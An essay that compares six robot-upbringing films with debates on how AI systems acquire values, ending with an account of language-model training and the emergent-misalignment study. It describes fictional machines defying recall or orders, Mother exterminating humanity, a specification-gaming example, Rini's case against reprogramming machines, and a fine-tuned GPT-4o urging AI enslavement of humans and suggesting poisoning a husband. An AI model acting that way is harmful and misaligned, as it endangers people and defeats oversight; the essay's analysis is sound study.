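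Other writers see Mother as a familiar kind of bad parent. TV Tropes calls her an allegory of abusive or overbearing mothers who set their children impossible standards. Green evidently saw her similarly, since a stage direction near the end says that Daughter looks at her as if "parting with an abusive parent". Steve Wandling is more forgiving in Film Obsessive's *‘I Am Mother’ Wants You To Teach Your Children Well*. He sees a story about the harm parents do when they lie to protect their children, and adds that parents often shield children from problems their own generation caused. Mother is an extreme example, because she frightens Daughter with a dead world that Mother herself destroyed.

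Mother could be both an abusive parent and a machine that follows its instructions. Nelson and Wright, who suggest the paperclip comparison, also believe that she sincerely cares, and find her more disturbing for it. In the film, however, the Woman tells Daughter that Mother feels nothing for her and can't.

Even if the Woman is right, Mother still held Daughter's hands when she learned to walk and applauded when she danced. Mother also once gave a child a toy rabbit, and the girl who scored 58 per cent presumably had one too. At the end of the script, Daughter gives her brother a similar rabbit and sings to him until he settles.

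## Three films that divide the credit differently

The Iron Giant's builders made a weapon that could learn, and it learned to reject that purpose. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the builder has foreseen this problem and fitted the robot with a switch that can turn off its learning. The robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) can learn a great deal, but he can't learn to stop loving his mother. In *The Wild Robot* (2024), a household robot brings up a gosling and changes in ways her manufacturer never intended.

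### A switch inside the Terminator's head

In James Cameron's first *Terminator* film (1984), a military computer called Skynet has turned on humanity and sends a killing machine back in time to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John, who will lead the human resistance. In the sequel, Skynet sends a more advanced machine after John himself, now ten, and the resistance sends a T-800, the model that once hunted his mother, to protect him. On the film website Cinephilia & Beyond, Cameron recalls wondering what he needed Arnold Schwarzenegger's character for, until it occurred to him that someone might have found another one in a vault and reprogrammed it. The machine therefore already has its mission to keep John alive before he first speaks to it.

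John soon discovers that it also has to obey him. He tells it to stand on one foot, and it does. He sets it on a passer-by for fun, and it draws a gun and is about to shoot when he screams at it to stop. He tells it that it can't go around killing people. When it asks why, he can only say that it just can't.

The Terminator obeys this order but still injures people. Outside the hospital where Sarah is held, it shoots a guard in the legs and assures John that he will live. Later it fires a huge machine gun at a row of police cars, and its visual display shows zero human casualties. The critic Owen Gleiberman complained of the film's "reckless indifference" to human life, since people maimed this way may face a lifetime of pain. The phrase describes the Terminator accurately, because anyone who had come to care about the guard would have looked for a way in without shooting him.

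We could distinguish obedience from a change of values by asking what the machine would do if John withdrew the order. The film comes close to testing this. When Sarah sets off to kill Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, the Terminator remarks that Dyson's death might prevent the war. John asks whether it still hasn't worked out why you can't kill people. It doesn't answer, although it has obeyed the rule since the night they met, without understanding the reason for it.

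A longer version of the film, on home video since 1993, has a scene that sharpens the distinction. After the escape from the hospital, John asks the Terminator whether it can learn things that nobody programmed into it. It says its processor is a learning computer, but Skynet sets the processor to read-only before sending a machine out alone. Sarah and John open its head and take out the chip, which shuts the machine down. Sarah wants to smash the chip, but John talks her out of it. They then reset the read-only switch and put the chip back.

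*The Terminator FAQ* (Loepelmann, 2001) lists this among the scenes Cameron cut because they slowed the film, repeated something or weakened the drama. The scene was Schwarzenegger's favourite, and he argued for keeping it. In the cinema version, the Terminator simply tells John that it learns from contact with people. The switch was still a considered idea. According to a fan blog's article, *All About The Design of the Terminator's CPU* (2023), Cameron consulted Larry Yaeger, an Apple engineer with a background in neural networks, on the design of the chip, and Yaeger later wrote about its read-only function.

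In the longer version, the Terminator spares the guard several hours before anyone resets the switch that lets it learn. It has stored John's order and applied it to a man it had never met, so read-only must still allow some new input. Presumably the machine can take in facts and commands but cannot change what it does with them or what it cares about. The guard therefore survives because the Terminator is obeying an order, although someone who has seen only the cinema version might credit John's moral teaching.

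Skynet has good reasons both to build a machine that can learn and to stop it from learning. A Terminator has to pass for human, and picking up human habits helps, but on a long mission with nobody to report to, it might also pick up human opinions. Skynet turned on its own makers after it became self-aware, so it knows that a thinking weapon can do this. The resistance rewrote the Terminator's mission but left its learning switched off, as Skynet had set it. Perhaps they missed the switch, or perhaps they too preferred a bodyguard that couldn't change its mind.

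In a table like Lewontin's for two models of robot, a Terminator with its switch set to read-only would have the same values whoever looked after it, though its conduct would still depend on its orders. With the switch reset, its values would depend on its guardian. That is an improvement only if the guardian is someone like John, since someone like Ninja in *Chappie* could have taught the same machine to enjoy killing.

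John mostly teaches the machine manners. In *Terminator 2*, an essay based on the published screenplay, Cox (1997) calls the machine a blank slate apart from its "mission imperatives", which he compares to a genetic code, and likens it to Frankenstein's creature. In his examples, it learns to say "no problemo" instead of "affirmative" and, in another deleted scene, to smile. But the mission is a very large exception, because the resistance programmed the machine to do nearly everything Sarah admires in it. She decides that of all John's would-be fathers, it is "the only one who measured up", because it will never leave him or hit him and would die to protect him.

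At the end, the Terminator destroys its rival in a vat of molten steel, and John throws in the remains of the machine from 1984, which Dyson's company was working from. The Terminator points out that one more chip remains, in its own head. John orders it not to go. It disobeys, and tells him that it now knows why people cry, although it could never cry itself.

The machine's programming could explain this behavior, even though it looks like the machine is acting on its own values. Its mission is to protect John, and its chip could bring back the computer that tried to have him killed, so the mission may outrank his orders, as Asimov's First Law outranks the Second. The machine also obeys its rule against destroying itself, telling Sarah that it cannot self-terminate, so she has to lower it into the steel.

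Sarah concludes in the closing voice-over, which Cox quotes, that a machine has learned "the value of human life". Cameron evidently agrees, since he called the Terminator's relationship with John the heart of the film and compared it to the Tin Man getting a heart in *The Wizard of Oz*. The comparison fits the Iron Giant better, because the Tin Man weeps over other people's troubles long before the Wizard gives him anything. The best evidence for Sarah's view is the thumbs-up that the Terminator gives John as it sinks. The crew added it during filming, and Linda Hamilton, who plays Sarah, thought it too sentimental. The mission doesn't explain the gesture, because it protects nobody and John hasn't ordered it, so the Terminator seems to want him to feel better.

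### Seven words

Stanley Kubrick worked on *A.I.* for about two decades, starting from Brian Aldiss's short story "Supertoys Last All Summer Long" (1969), and Steven Spielberg wrote and directed it after Kubrick's death. In the film, set in the 22nd century, Professor Hobby of the company Cybertronics designs a robot child who can love. The company gives the prototype, David, to Henry Swinton, an employee, and his wife, Monica. Their own son, Martin, is in suspended animation with a disease that nobody can cure.

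At first David doesn't love anyone. He follows Monica around the house, smiles at the wrong moments and calls her by her first name, and she finds him so unnerving that she shuts him in a closet. Then she decides to keep him. With her hand on the back of his neck, she reads out seven unrelated words, beginning with "cirrus" and ending with "tulip", and then her name and his. His face softens, and he calls her Mommy.

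This is the closest any of these films comes to a controlled experiment. David has the same body, home and mother a minute before Monica reads the code as he does a minute after, so her treatment of him cannot account for the difference. Hobby built the love in, and Monica switched it on and filled in the name. None of the parenting styles that Arriola-Mendoza and colleagues describe could have made David love Monica before the code or stop loving her after it.

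Doctors unexpectedly cure Martin, who comes home and resents David. He persuades David to creep up on Monica at night and cut off a lock of her hair, and the scissors poke her in the eye. At a pool party, one of Martin's friends pokes David with a knife. David's self-protection programming makes him cling to Martin, and they both fall into the water, where Martin nearly drowns. David means no harm either time. The first accident comes from a lie, like Chappie's crimes, and the second from a reflex, like the Giant's response to the toy gun. But Henry sees only that his son is in danger, and he persuades Monica to take David back to Cybertronics, which will destroy him. She can't go through with it and leaves him in a forest instead.

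David loves Monica just as much after this. She has read him *Pinocchio*, and he concludes that she would want him back if the Blue Fairy turned him into a real boy. He is pursuing a goal his makers gave him, guided by a false belief he learned at home about how to reach it. He searches for the fairy, finds a statue of her in a flooded amusement park at Coney Island, and keeps asking it to make him real until his power runs out. When he wakes two thousand years later, he still wants Monica.

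Many human children also keep loving parents who leave them, so constancy alone doesn't make David's love mechanical. But an abandoned child can usually become attached to someone else. A robot called Gigolo Joe risks his freedom for David, and Teddy, a robot bear, stays with him from the forest to the end of the film. David is fond of them both, but neither changes what he wants.

Kubrick described the project as a "picaresque robot version of Pinocchio", but the two stories treat upbringing very differently. Carlo Collodi's puppet is lazy and untruthful, and becomes a real boy after he has learned to work hard and look after his father. David is devoted from the moment Monica finishes reading, and he has nothing to learn that would help him. In Hobby's office he smashes another David to pieces, shouting that he is the only one and that the other can't have Monica. Nobody taught him this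 violence, which was perhaps always likely in a being whose love is fixed on one person and who can't bear to lose her.

Early in A.I. Artificial Intelligence, one of Hobby's colleagues asks him what responsibility a person would have towards a robot that genuinely loved them. Hobby replies that God created Adam to love him. His answer is evasive, and the precedent isn't encouraging, since God later expelled Adam from Eden.

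In Monica's defence, she didn't design David, nobody can love on demand, and she had reason to fear for Martin. Leaving David in the forest also saved him from being destroyed at the factory. But she read out the imprinting code even though Henry had told her that it was irreversible and that Cybertronics would destroy any child whose family returned him. She couldn't promise to love David, but she could have waited until she was sure she would keep him before making him need her. Once he did, she owed him at least a home or someone willing to provide one.

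Hobby owes David more. He knew that some families would change their minds, because the company had a rule for such cases, which was to destroy the child. When David reaches him, Hobby is delighted and explains that his team had found David some time before but kept out of sight to see where his desires would take him. He marvels that nobody taught David how to chase a dream, and he has more Davids boxed and ready for delivery. Unlike Victor Frankenstein, who ran away from a creature who wanted company, Hobby made a creature who could want only one person's company, watched him suffer for lack of it, and treated the result as a successful test.

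David would surely refuse to let the company undo the imprinting, though that would be an obvious remedy. He no more wants to stop loving Monica than a grieving father wants a pill that would make him forget his child. By Frankfurt's standard, the love is as much his own as anyone's, since he endorses it without reservation, and erasing it for a customer's convenience would wrong him in a different way. The important decision is therefore the decision to build him. Once David has heard the seven words, everyone who deals with him has only bad choices. The people who could have prevented this are the ones who made his love permanent and sold him to customers who could abandon him.

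At the end, robots of the far future rebuild Monica from the lock of hair that Teddy kept, but she can live for only one day. Henry and Martin are absent, and as she falls asleep she tells David that she has always loved him. Many people blamed Spielberg for the sweetness of this ending, but Ian Watson, who wrote the story for Kubrick, said that the last twenty minutes were close to what Kubrick had wanted. The ending is also less sweet than it looks, because nobody asks Monica whether she wants this. The robots make her to meet David's need for a mother, much as Hobby made David to meet other people's need for a child.

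### What Roz learns from a gosling

Imprinting, Hobby's term for the seven words, comes from the study of animals, especially young birds that attach themselves to whatever they see first. In *The Wild Robot*, which Chris Sanders based on a 2016 novel by Peter Brown, a gosling imprints on a machine. A storm washes a shipment of robots onto an island with no people, and only one, ROZZUM unit 7134, still works. Her model's name refers to *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot".

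Roz, as she comes to call herself, is a domestic helper who must complete any task a customer gives her. On the island she has no customers. The animals run from her or attack her, so she sits still for days and listens until she can understand them. They have no tasks for her either. While fleeing from a bear, she falls on a goose's nest and crushes everything in it except one egg. The gosling that hatches takes her for his mother. An opossum named Pinktail explains that Roz now has a job. The gosling, Brightbill, must learn to eat, swim and fly before the geese migrate in the autumn.

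At first, Roz looks after Brightbill for much the same reason that the Terminator looks after John. An opossum has given her the assignment, and she is built to carry out assignments. Her ability to learn is also part of the design. She climbs a cliff by copying a crab, and she learns to be a mother by asking animals who know more than she does. The robot parent in *I Am Mother* also gets better with practice, but she never reconsiders what she is raising children for. Roz does reconsider this, because her assignment turns out to have an end.

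When Brightbill learns to fly and leaves with the flock, all three parts of Roz's assignment are complete. A robot who only wanted to finish tasks would now signal the manufacturer, Universal Dynamics, to collect her. Roz turns on her transmitter, then turns it off again. That winter, she and a fox named Fink go out in a deadly snowstorm to bring the other animals into her shelter. Nobody has asked her to, and she keeps going until her power fails. Her design as a helper robot could explain the rescue, but it is harder to explain in that way why she runs from the company's robots when they come for her in the spring.

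At the end, Roz goes back to Universal Dynamics because the company would otherwise keep attacking the island, and she means to return to the island later. Her reason comes from a year of living with Brightbill and his neighbours, although her programming had required the same action from the beginning. Anyone who judged her only by her movements would conclude that the company had got its robot back in working order, but she still knows Brightbill when he visits her at work.

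The island holds another robot of Roz's design, one that never raised a gosling. Roz finds the parts of this ROZZUM, puts her together and asks her what to do. The other robot hands over her transmitter and tells Roz to go back to the factory. The comparison is limited because the second robot had been broken for months and awake for only a few minutes, but it does suggest that the difference between them lies in what happened to Roz. Universal Dynamics seems to agree, since Vontra, the robot it sends to retrieve Roz, is after her memories.

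Sanders wanted to avoid the usual film robot who goes straight from having no emotions to having them. Since Roz's face hardly moves, he relied on Lupita Nyong'o to change the voice gradually over the story. Brown told the filmmakers his theme was that kindness can be a survival skill. The trailer used a grander version of the idea, "Sometimes, to survive, we must become more than we were programmed to be."

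That line has the same weakness as "You are who you choose to be" in *The Iron Giant*, because it leaves out what in Roz does the overriding and how it got there. The problem is greatest near the end, when Vontra has apparently shut Roz down and Roz's love for Brightbill restarts her. Although love might explain why a working robot disobeys, it can't explain how a robot with no working systems feels anything.

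"Programming" can mean two things. It can mean the company's instructions, such as to complete tasks and return to the factory, and Roz certainly acts against those. It can also mean everything that determines how she works, including the part that learns. She can't act against that any more than a person can think without using a brain, and it is what allows her to override her instructions. Asimov's Speedy was likewise still following his positronic circuits when he stopped short of the selenium. The difference is that Roz's attachment to Brightbill grew on the island, where the engineers could not set its strength.

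This account is less stirring than the trailer's, but it credits the right people. The engineers built Roz to be capable of attachment, whether or not they meant to, and Brightbill gave her someone to be attached to. Pinktail and the others showed her how to act on that attachment. The account doesn't explain why all this learning made her good. She could have learned from the same island that the strong eat the weak, as most of its inhabitants believed when she arrived.

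Brown's idea about kindness is part of the answer. Roz gets nowhere with the animals while they fear her, and her life improves as she becomes useful to them, so a machine that repeats whatever works would drift towards helping. Self-interest could also explain the truce she arranges in the shelter, because any animal that started a fight there might end up outside in the snow. But an animal that keeps the peace only because it benefits from it ought to stop in the spring, and the island's predators don't, though the film never makes clear what they live on afterwards. Roz also gives up her home for the others' sake, which doesn't help her survive. She started with only a list of three objectives, but by then she cares about the others for themselves. The most likely source is the one the opossum pointed out, months of feeding and worrying about somebody smaller, and parents often report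 something similar.

Universal Dynamics could have prevented all of it by setting the robot to read-only, as Skynet does. The robot would then have completed its tasks, or failed to find any, and waited on the beach. But a company that sells the same robot to every kind of household needs one that can adapt to people its engineers have never met, and that ability also lets it adapt to a goose.

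## What the films share, where they differ, and what the parent-and-child picture assumes

Universal Dynamics loses Roz because she can learn, while Cybertronics builds a child whose love no experience can change. The other four films fall somewhere between, and the credit does not always belong where the characters put it:

| Film | Built in | Who teaches | How | What tests the result | Which source wins |
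|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Iron Giant* | Weapons, a reflex to return fire, an unexplained gentleness | Hogarth, a boy of nine | A comic-book hero, a talk about death, friendship | An army's attack, then a missile | Upbringing, though Hogarth calls it choice |
| *Chappie* | Fear, attachment, fast learning | Deon, Yolandi and Ninja | Promises, comfort, training, lies | A robbery, a death, a failing battery | Upbringing for his rules, design for his feelings |
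| *I Am Mother* | In Mother, a directive to care for humanity; in Daughter, human nature | Nobody on screen teaches Mother; Mother teaches Daughter | Lessons, affection, lies, yearly exams | A wounded stranger at the door | Design in Mother; upbringing or selection in Daughter |
| *Terminator 2* | A mission to protect John, obedience to him | John, aged ten | Orders, slang, company | One last chip, in its own head | Upbringing according to Sarah, but mostly design |
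| *A.I.* | Permanent love for whoever reads out the code | Monica, briefly | Seven words, a home, *Pinocchio* | Abandonment | Design |
| *The Wild Robot* | A drive to finish tasks, an ability to learn | A gosling and his neighbours | Need, example, advice | An empty nest, a snowstorm, the company's recall | Looking after someone |

Roz needs her own entry in the last column because hardly anybody looks after her, and she gets her values from looking after someone else. Mother also spends years looking after children, but she already had her values when she began.

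### The usual story and the film that breaks it

Four of the machines start out innocent, and the writers have removed each one's past. The Giant has forgotten his orders, Chappie's program has only just started running, David is new from the factory, and Roz washes up where nobody can give her instructions. A machine with no history has done nothing wrong, so an audience can like it before it has learned anything. The Terminator is a partial exception, since it bears no malice but will shoot a passer-by if a child tells it to. Mother is a clear exception, since she kills nearly everyone on Earth before she starts raising her first child.

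In *The Iron Giant* and *Chappie*, one affectionate carer outweighs a great deal of bad company. Hogarth has only a few days with the Giant and an army against him. Yolandi has less than a week with Chappie, who spends much of it with Ninja. Both robots end up with the values of the person who was kind to them, although Ninja still gets Chappie to rob a van by lying to him. In *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, neither Monica's affection nor her leaving can change how much David loves her. In *I Am Mother*, Mother is both the affectionate carer and the bad company.

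The machine usually shows what it has learned by giving something up. The Giant flies into a missile, the Terminator is lowered into molten steel, Chappie uses the mind-copying machine on Deon before himself, and Roz hands herself over to the company. These acts are evidence of learning because a machine that cared only about itself would do none of them. But most of the sacrifices are temporary. The Giant puts himself back together, Chappie gets a new body, and Roz intends to go home. Only the Terminator's loss is permanent. Mother guides the gun to her own chest, which in another film would be a parent's sacrifice, but she has many other bodies and speaks through one of them that same night.

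Refusals can also mislead, because the machine may only be following an earlier order, as the Terminator perhaps is when it won't stay with John. This doubt applies less to Chappie's refusal to shoot people, since only a promise stops him.

In most of the films, the organisation that built the machine is also the main threat to it. Tetravaal tries to destroy Chappie, Cybertronics destroys any child whose family sends him back, and Universal Dynamics wants Roz's memories. Skynet built the Terminator's whole line to kill people. The Giant's builders never appear, so the threat to him comes from an army that had no part in making him. Mother's builders are presumably dead, and she is the only institution left.

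The companies have a better case than the films make it seem. Each wants to switch off a powerful machine that has stopped following instructions, which would normally be sensible. The audience knows the machine is kind because the director has shown it being kind in private, in moments such as Chappie's with the dog, which nobody at Tetravaal saw.

Mother also goes wrong in a way that engineers worry about. Henrickson (2020) reviews the essay collection *AI Narratives*, in which Gabriel Recchia complains that robots on screen go haywire or rebel, while real systems are more likely to follow their instructions in ways nobody intended. In Recchia's example, an AI that has to keep a pancake in the air for as long as possible lobs it. Mother similarly carries out her task of looking after humanity in a way nobody intended.

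### What comes with the word "child"

*Artificial Intelligence and the Parent–Child Narrative* (Singler, 2020), a chapter of *AI Narratives*, begins with the biological analogies people use to think about AI. These analogies lead people to treat machines as human. Because "anthropomorphism" is a vague charge, the anthropologist Beth Singler uses cognitive anthropology to identify which human attributes people project onto machines in stories. She argues that these attributes bring cultural assumptions with them, and uses ethnographic research to show what we assume about human children, and so about artificial ones, when we tell these stories.

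Chappie shows why it helps to be specific about a robot's traits. Blomkamp gives him a fear of death and a need for comfort, and could have given him either without the other. Once we think of him as a child, we also tend to assume that he is innocent, that somebody owes him care, and that he will grow up. None of this follows from a need for comfort. A stray dog needs comfort too, but we don't expect it to take on adult responsibilities.

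People in other times and places have thought about children differently. The anthropologist David Lancy describes societies that treasure children as innocents ("cherubs"), societies that value them mainly for the work they will do ("chattel"), and societies that suspect an unwelcome baby is not properly human ("changelings"). All three attitudes appear in *Chappie*. Yolandi sees a cherub, Tetravaal sees its property, and the young men with the petrol bomb see a thing that only looks alive. Blomkamp sides with Yolandi, as the other directors side with their affectionate carers, so all three directors rely on a modern Western view of childhood to decide who is right about the machine.

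The parent-and-child picture also gives parents most of the credit for how a child turns out. Pinker's evidence that a shared home has little effect on adult personality casts doubt on this. If eighteen years in one family rather than another makes so little difference, it is remarkable that Hogarth succeeds with the Giant within days.

Children also learn from other children, and most of these machines have no equals to learn from. Hamilton and Piper (2025), in *The Evolution of AI Characters in Children's Literature*, propose a test for such stories, modelled on the Bechdel test for women in films. They ask whether two AI characters talk to each other about something other than humanity. Peter Brown's novel *The Wild Robot* fails because the other robots arrive as enemies and are destroyed before Roz can have any real exchange with them. In the film, Roz at least asks another ROZZUM for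 advice. Chappie meets no robot with a mind like his own until Deon becomes one.

Hamilton and Piper also describe a "Pinocchio paradigm", in which an artificial being longs to become human or to win human approval. Of the six, only David wants to be a real boy. The Giant wants to be Superman, who is an alien.

Davidson's *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans* reports that Singler extends her argument to parents. She notes that the creators of AI "children", in films such as *Tron: Legacy* and *Star Trek: Insurrection*, are nearly always men, although it takes both sexes to produce a human child. She thinks this supports a wider story about who can do science. The leading designers in the films discussed here, Deon, Vincent, Hobby and Dyson, are also all men. Most of the tenderness comes from women, boys, and machines with women's voices. Hamilton and Piper worry that characters like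 Roz, who is valued for her caring, teach children to think of caring as women's work. Mother is an odd case because she uses her woman's voice and her patience to conceal an extermination.

*AI Narratives* argues that stories about intelligent machines are part of the background against which people develop real ones. If so, we would expect AI researchers to talk like parents, and some do. In "We Did Our Best!", an essay in The New York Review of Books (2026), Meghan O'Gieblyn recalls a friend asking whether AI research, which is roughly 70 per cent male, existed because men envied women's ability to create life. O'Gieblyn was doubtful, because while writing a book about AI she had met many researchers who seemed to confuse a product with a child, and the women seemed, if anything, more prone to this than the men. Some confessed to maternal feelings towards their machines.

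O'Gieblyn's impression suggests that envy is not the whole explanation. It does not contradict Singler's, because Singler is discussing characters in films and O'Gieblyn is describing people she came across. O'Gieblyn's main example is Fei-Fei Li, who gave a TED talk in 2015 with a photograph of her son on the screen behind her. Li traced her breakthrough in computer vision to the insight that nobody tells children how to see and that they learn it from experience and examples.

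Li's comparison is about perception. A child who has learned to recognise a cat has acquired a skill and some beliefs, but we would need a further argument to show that she learns in the same way not to hurt it. It is easy to extend the metaphor from one kind of learning to the other because human children do both at once.

### Values that nobody can write down

The main argument for treating a machine as a child is that the alternative, written rules, works badly. Chappie keeps his promise not to use a gun but breaks Vincent's arm with his hands. The Terminator obeys John's order not to kill people but shoots a guard in the legs. Deon and John would not have approved of these acts, but they had not thought to forbid them.

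Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, gives a harder example. A pianist has gangrene in her dominant hand and will die unless a surgeon amputates it. She swears that she would rather die than lose the ability to play, but she has a fever and may not mean it. A robot surgeon that follows Asimov's First Law must prevent harm, but the law doesn't specify whether the harm to prevent is the loss of her hand or the loss of her life. Rini teaches medical ethics, and she wants her students to be able to explain the moral reasons for their positions on such cases, but she doesn't try to get them to agree.

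Rini concludes that making robots' nature resemble ours would take "more than a few laws", and that training them to think as we do might be simplest. Her argument can be taken further. Nobody has written rules that settle the pianist's case and all others like it, yet people regularly bring up children who handle hard cases tolerably well. Upbringing must therefore pass on something that parents cannot put into words. If it is the only method known to do this, engineers have a strong reason to copy it.

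Another reason the rules are missing is that we often don't know what we want, or want things that conflict, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*. She could finish her column on time only by turning off the internet, which she found irresistible even though scrolling made her miserable. A machine told to give her what she wanted would have had trouble deciding between the column and the internet. Parents already face the problem of creating intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them, and she says they "somehow" manage it.

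Machine learning makes it tempting to compare building a robot to raising a child. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Stinson explains that an older tradition in AI tried to fill machines with facts and strategies, whereas machine learning gives them one ability, to learn, in the hope that intelligence will develop much as it does in children. Stinson and Gopnik both discuss Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people raise digital creatures from birth to adolescence and have to work out when to dictate and when to let go. Chiang's characters have years to do this, whereas Chappie, the robot Deon teaches, has a battery that lasts five days.

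The argument does not show that upbringing is the only way to get values nobody can state. A dog breeder can select for gentleness without being able to define it, and Mother may be doing the same with girls, though the ones she rejects end up in her incinerator. Upbringing can also run into the same trouble as programmed rules. Deon and John mostly give instructions, and a spoken rule leaves the same gaps as one in the program. Hogarth does better by giving the Giant a comic-book hero to imitate, because the Giant can ask himself what Superman would do in a situation that Hogarth never thought of.

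Rini doesn't want parents, human or otherwise, to produce copies of themselves. She considers two accounts of morality. On the one she calls Celestial, moral truth is the same for every rational being, so a clever machine might understand it better than we do. She imagines a driverless car taking your two children to school when three children you don't know step into the road. The car swerves into a flooded ditch and drowns your two to save the three. Perhaps it was right, but we couldn't tell a machine with better morals from one that had gone badly wrong, and we would switch off both.

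Rini describes an account she calls Organic, in which morality grows out of the nature of a particular kind of being. If so, human morality might not suit a machine that is never born and doesn't age. If we trained one to think like us anyway, it would eventually ask why we had made it that way, and the honest answer would be that it was useful and safe for us. Rini thinks the machine would suffer to learn this, as people do when they discover that others have shaped their sense of duty for their own benefit. Chappie comes close to asking this question when he finds out about his battery.

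Her solution is to treat intelligent machines as we treat teenagers. If they can give reasons we understand, even if we disagree, we should argue with them and try to persuade them, but not reprogram them. We should step in only to prevent obvious, immediate harm. In time they may reach moral conclusions that none of us accept.

Most of the films don't put their human characters to this test, because by the end the Giant, Roz and the Terminator all want things that a decent viewer wants too. Only Mother reaches a conclusion that nobody else accepts, and she can explain it. Her reasons probably meet Rini's standard, since one can see why somebody might be moved by the prospect of a kinder human race. Killing everyone is plainly immediate harm, so Rini would allow people to stop her. But by the time the harm was obvious, Mother had an army of robots. Waiting until harm is immediate is a good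 policy with teenagers partly because their parents can usually still stop them at that point.

### What a child brings to its lessons

Gopnik mentions that both children and their carers have sophisticated mental abilities that let values pass from one generation to the next. The main objection to picturing a machine as a child is that a machine has such abilities only if its builders provide them or its training produces them.

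The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the objection in Read the Sequences' *Detached Lever Fallacy*. He retells an old television story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries off the lever that controls this ability and takes it to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was attached to. Yudkowsky thinks that people who propose to raise an AI in a loving family make the same mistake, because the effect of kind treatment depends on machinery inside the child.

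The mistake is easy to make because we can see how children are treated, and this varies from child to child, while their underlying machinery is hidden and roughly the same in all of them. Yudkowsky's examples are that you could not bring up a fish as a Mormon or send a lizard to college. Even children do not simply absorb what is around them. When they grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages without proper grammar, they develop a language with proper grammar. Soviet schools, he says, could not turn children into selfless workers, because no upbringing we know of has that effect on human beings.

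He also argues that a machine which becomes kind when people treat it kindly would be harder to build than one which is kind anyway. He compares it to an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather, which needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and a connection between the sensor and the fur. Engineers who wanted a machine to answer kindness with kindness would likewise have to build the kindness, a way to recognise good treatment, and a link between them. If they could do all that, they could build just the kindness. On this argument, somebody would have had to design Model A, the robot in the earlier table whose conduct depends on its guardian.

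Psychologists disagree about how early children's moral tendencies appear. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies preferred a toy figure that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. When 37 laboratories later repeated the experiment, babies chose the helper about half the time. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with either result, because it assumes only that babies have something lizards lack, which turns good treatment into good character.

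The comparison with fur has an exception. A machine that imitated whoever was nearest would be as kind or cruel as the people it copied, and nobody would have to build in kindness. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Rini discusses, was close to this. It learned to talk from people on Twitter, and within hours trolls had it praising photographs of Hitler.

But the machines in these films don't imitate in this way. Chappie copies Ninja's walk and slang but not his willingness to kill. The Giant sees Superman and Atomo in one pile of comics and takes to Superman. If good company changes a machine's values and bad company mostly doesn't, the machine must already be able to tell the two apart and prefer the good. So the pattern that seems to be the strongest evidence for upbringing, in which one loving carer outweighs everyone else, depends heavily on design.

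Yudkowsky and Rini disagree most sharply about whether an AI could resent its makers as a teenager resents their parents. Rini expects a machine that reasons as we do to understand resentment, and so to be capable of it. Yudkowsky doubts that programmers will write, line by line, the code that makes an AI hate them when it feels deprived. His doubt is reasonable, since a historian can understand a feud without joining it. But engineers now train systems on vast amounts of human writing instead of coding them line by line, and a system might pick up human reactions to kindness and cruelty from that writing without anyone designing them. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

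Of the six films, *A.I.* presents the problem most clearly. Monica's seven words are a lever in Yudkowsky's sense, and the film shows that Hobby built the machinery they set off. The words would have no effect on a machine without it. In the longer version of *Terminator 2*, company can change a machine only if its designers allow it to learn, but the film never explains why such a machine would learn kindness in particular. *Chappie* goes about as far as *Terminator 2*, since Deon sets out to write a program with feelings but leaves its teachers to supply nearly everything else.

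*The Wild Robot* shows both cases. Brightbill attaches himself to Roz at once because geese evolved to do that, while she takes him on as a task. The film shows that she lacks his instinct, but doesn't explain how she later acquires something just as strong. *The Iron Giant* assumes that a weapon from another planet will respond to friendship as a lonely boy would.

*I Am Mother* avoids the difficulty by making the pupil human. When Mother tries one kind of music after another on a crying baby until something works, she relies on a capacity to respond that the baby already has. Daughter's inborn human capacities may be why she turns out so much kinder than her teacher.

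Some researchers now want to build in the machinery that would make a machine look after us. Wilson, in the newsletter *This is Precious*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's hope for "super-intelligent caring AI mothers", most of whom would not want to lose their maternal instinct because they would not want us to die. O'Gieblyn describes the parent-child relationship between creator and machine as "becoming reversed", and Hinton would reverse it completely. His proposal is consistent with Yudkowsky's point, because it relies on design to make the machine care. Mother in *I Am Mother* has something like the instinct he wants and never tries to remove it, but her builders failed to ensure that it covered individual people as well as the species.

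## How the films' claims compare with evidence from real AI systems

Present-day language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained rather than raised from day to day. Their builders start with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. They feed it an enormous amount of text and make it predict each next word or part of a word, adjusting the weights so that the right word becomes a little more likely. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue a sermon or a villain's speech, but it has no settled character. Pretraining doesn't fit neatly into either design or upbringing. The builders finish it before anyone teaches the model how to behave, but most of the text is whatever people happened to write.

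The builders then train the model to play one part, a helpful assistant. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely, much as Turing planned for his child machine. Some companies also write down the character they want the model to have. Anthropic calls its description of Claude a constitution, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on documents about the constitution, on answers that follow it, and on a varied set of reinforcement-learning tasks.

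### Bad company

Researchers can train two copies of the same model differently and compare the results, which nobody in the films can do with a robot. There was no such comparison when trolls corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and Tay had mostly imitated them. A later experiment is more surprising because the model went wrong in ways that its training had not covered.

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI wanted to study a model that writes insecure code, code that hackers can exploit. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The data did not identify the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When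 the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. When they told it they were fed up with a husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

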